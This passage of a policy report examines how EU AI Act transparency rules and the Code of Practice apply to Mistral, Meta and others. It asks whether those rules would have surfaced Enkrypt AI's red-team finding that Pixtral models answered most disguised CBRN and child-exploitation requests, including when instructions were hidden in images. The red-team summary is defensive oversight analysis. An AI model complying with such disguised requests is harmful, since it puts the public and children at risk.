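Meta published the same kind of document as the two signatories and received the same transparency grade as Mistral. It is the only one of the three with no model on the Lab's list of missing summaries, though it has fewer models to document. Meta wasn't slower either. Maynard, who collects such summaries on a personal website, had an entry for Meta on 19 July 2026, nearly two weeks before the probable date of Mistral's.

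Signing the Code also didn't get signatories to publish their summaries on time. Open Future pointed out in December 2025 that Mistral, OpenAI and Google had all signed it and released new models without a proper summary. Their behaviour changed as enforcement approached. By 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission's powers began, the Lab had found 39 summaries, many from providers that hadn't published one before.

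The AI Office sent copyright requests later that month, which Mondaq says went to companies that still had no detailed summary. Mistral had published its Ministral summaries by then, so it probably wasn't among the recipients.

Signing the Code can't explain much of what the Ministral summary describes, because Mistral collected the data up to July 2025, the month it committed to the Code. If its crawlers respected robots.txt throughout, as Mistral states, they were already doing so before it signed.

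Two comparisons across the industry suggest that signing had at most a small effect. Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed scored 11.2 points higher on average in the 2025 index than those that didn't, mostly because they disclosed more about how people use their models. But the Code appeared midway through the researchers' work, so most of the gap probably existed already, since companies that disclose a lot have less to lose by signing. Wan and colleagues also thought the EU's rules had barely affected transparency so far.

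Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, assessed 39 models for use in German public administration, a year after the Code came out. On transparency, signatories averaged 27.6 and non-signatories 26.3, and the signatories did no better on training data or compute. The 1.3-point difference is too small to credit to the Code, given how much else differs between the two groups.

The best evidence that signing had an effect is Large 3's technical documentation. The law probably didn't require Mistral to write it, and the passage on data uses a heading from the Code's form. Mistral might have written it anyway, because business customers ask for such documentation and Mistral needs similar documents for its closed models. But the Code provided a format and encouraged Mistral to publish.

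The Code might also have more influence on companies that already have safety frameworks. Wan and colleagues cite Google, whose latest framework covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks named in the Code's safety chapter. Mistral has no public framework that could show a similar change.

### Would the rules have revealed the Pixtral results?

In May 2025 Enkrypt AI reported that the two Pixtral models had answered most of its disguised requests about CBRN weapons and child sexual exploitation material (CSEM). The EU's duties don't yet apply to models that old. The table shows who would learn of each finding under the EU's rules if Mistral had released both models today and Enkrypt had never run its study.

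| Enkrypt's finding | The public | Downstream providers | The AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The models answered 90% of the CBRN prompts | No | Only if Mistral had tested for this and answered a specific question | If Mistral had tested for it and the office asked; Mistral would have to test a systemic-risk model |
| They answered a large share of the CSEM prompts | No, only a general account of how Mistral filtered its training data | Only if Mistral had tested for this and answered a specific question | If Mistral had tested for it and the office asked |
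| Hiding the instruction in an image got harmful answers | No | Only if Mistral had tried this and answered a specific question | If Mistral had tried it and the office asked; likely in thorough tests of a systemic-risk model |
| They failed far more often than GPT-4o and Claude | No | No | Only if the office ran its own comparison |

The public would get the training summary, in which Mistral would probably describe its filters and classifiers in a few general sentences, as it did for Ministral 3 8B. Those descriptions could all be true even if the model answered nine out of ten disguised questions about weapons.

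The information downstream providers could get would depend on the licence. Pixtral 12B's Apache 2.0 licence qualifies for the open-source exemption, so Mistral would owe them no information about that model. Pixtral Large has a research licence, which doesn't qualify. A company with a commercial licence for Pixtral Large would receive the acceptable-use policy and a description of the data. It could also ask Mistral how the model responds to requests for sexual content about children, though Mistral could share only the results it has.

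The AI Office has the same problem. The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) limits requests for the form's contents to what the office strictly needs for its work at the time. The office could use its broader powers to demand any existing safety results, but if Mistral had tested Pixtral only on image questions and general knowledge, it would have no results about weapons to report.

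Mistral had committed, before Pixtral's release, to stress-test its models for their ability to produce CSEM. If it kept that commitment, it should have child safety results that the office could ask for. But the office would first need a reason to ask, and it might not have had one without Enkrypt's study.

The answer would be different if Pixtral Large counted as posing systemic risk. With 124 billion parameters, it would cross the compute threshold after a little over 13 trillion training tokens, which is plausible for a model of its time. Mistral would then have to run adversarial tests and, under the Code, assess the risk from CBRN weapons and send the results to the AI Office in a Model Report. CSEM isn't one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, although signatories must also look for others. The much smaller Pixtral 12B almost certainly wouldn't count as posing systemic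 risk, so nobody would have to test it for CBRN or CSEM risks.

Even then, only the AI Office would be sure to see the results.

The rules are more useful once somebody outside the company has found a problem. For a new model, the AI Office could respond to a study like Enkrypt's by asking Mistral for its own results, and could test the model if Mistral's answers were inadequate. A downstream provider could cite the study in a complaint. But Mistral doesn't have to document anything for the Pixtral models Enkrypt tested until August 2027, more than two years after Enkrypt published its findings.
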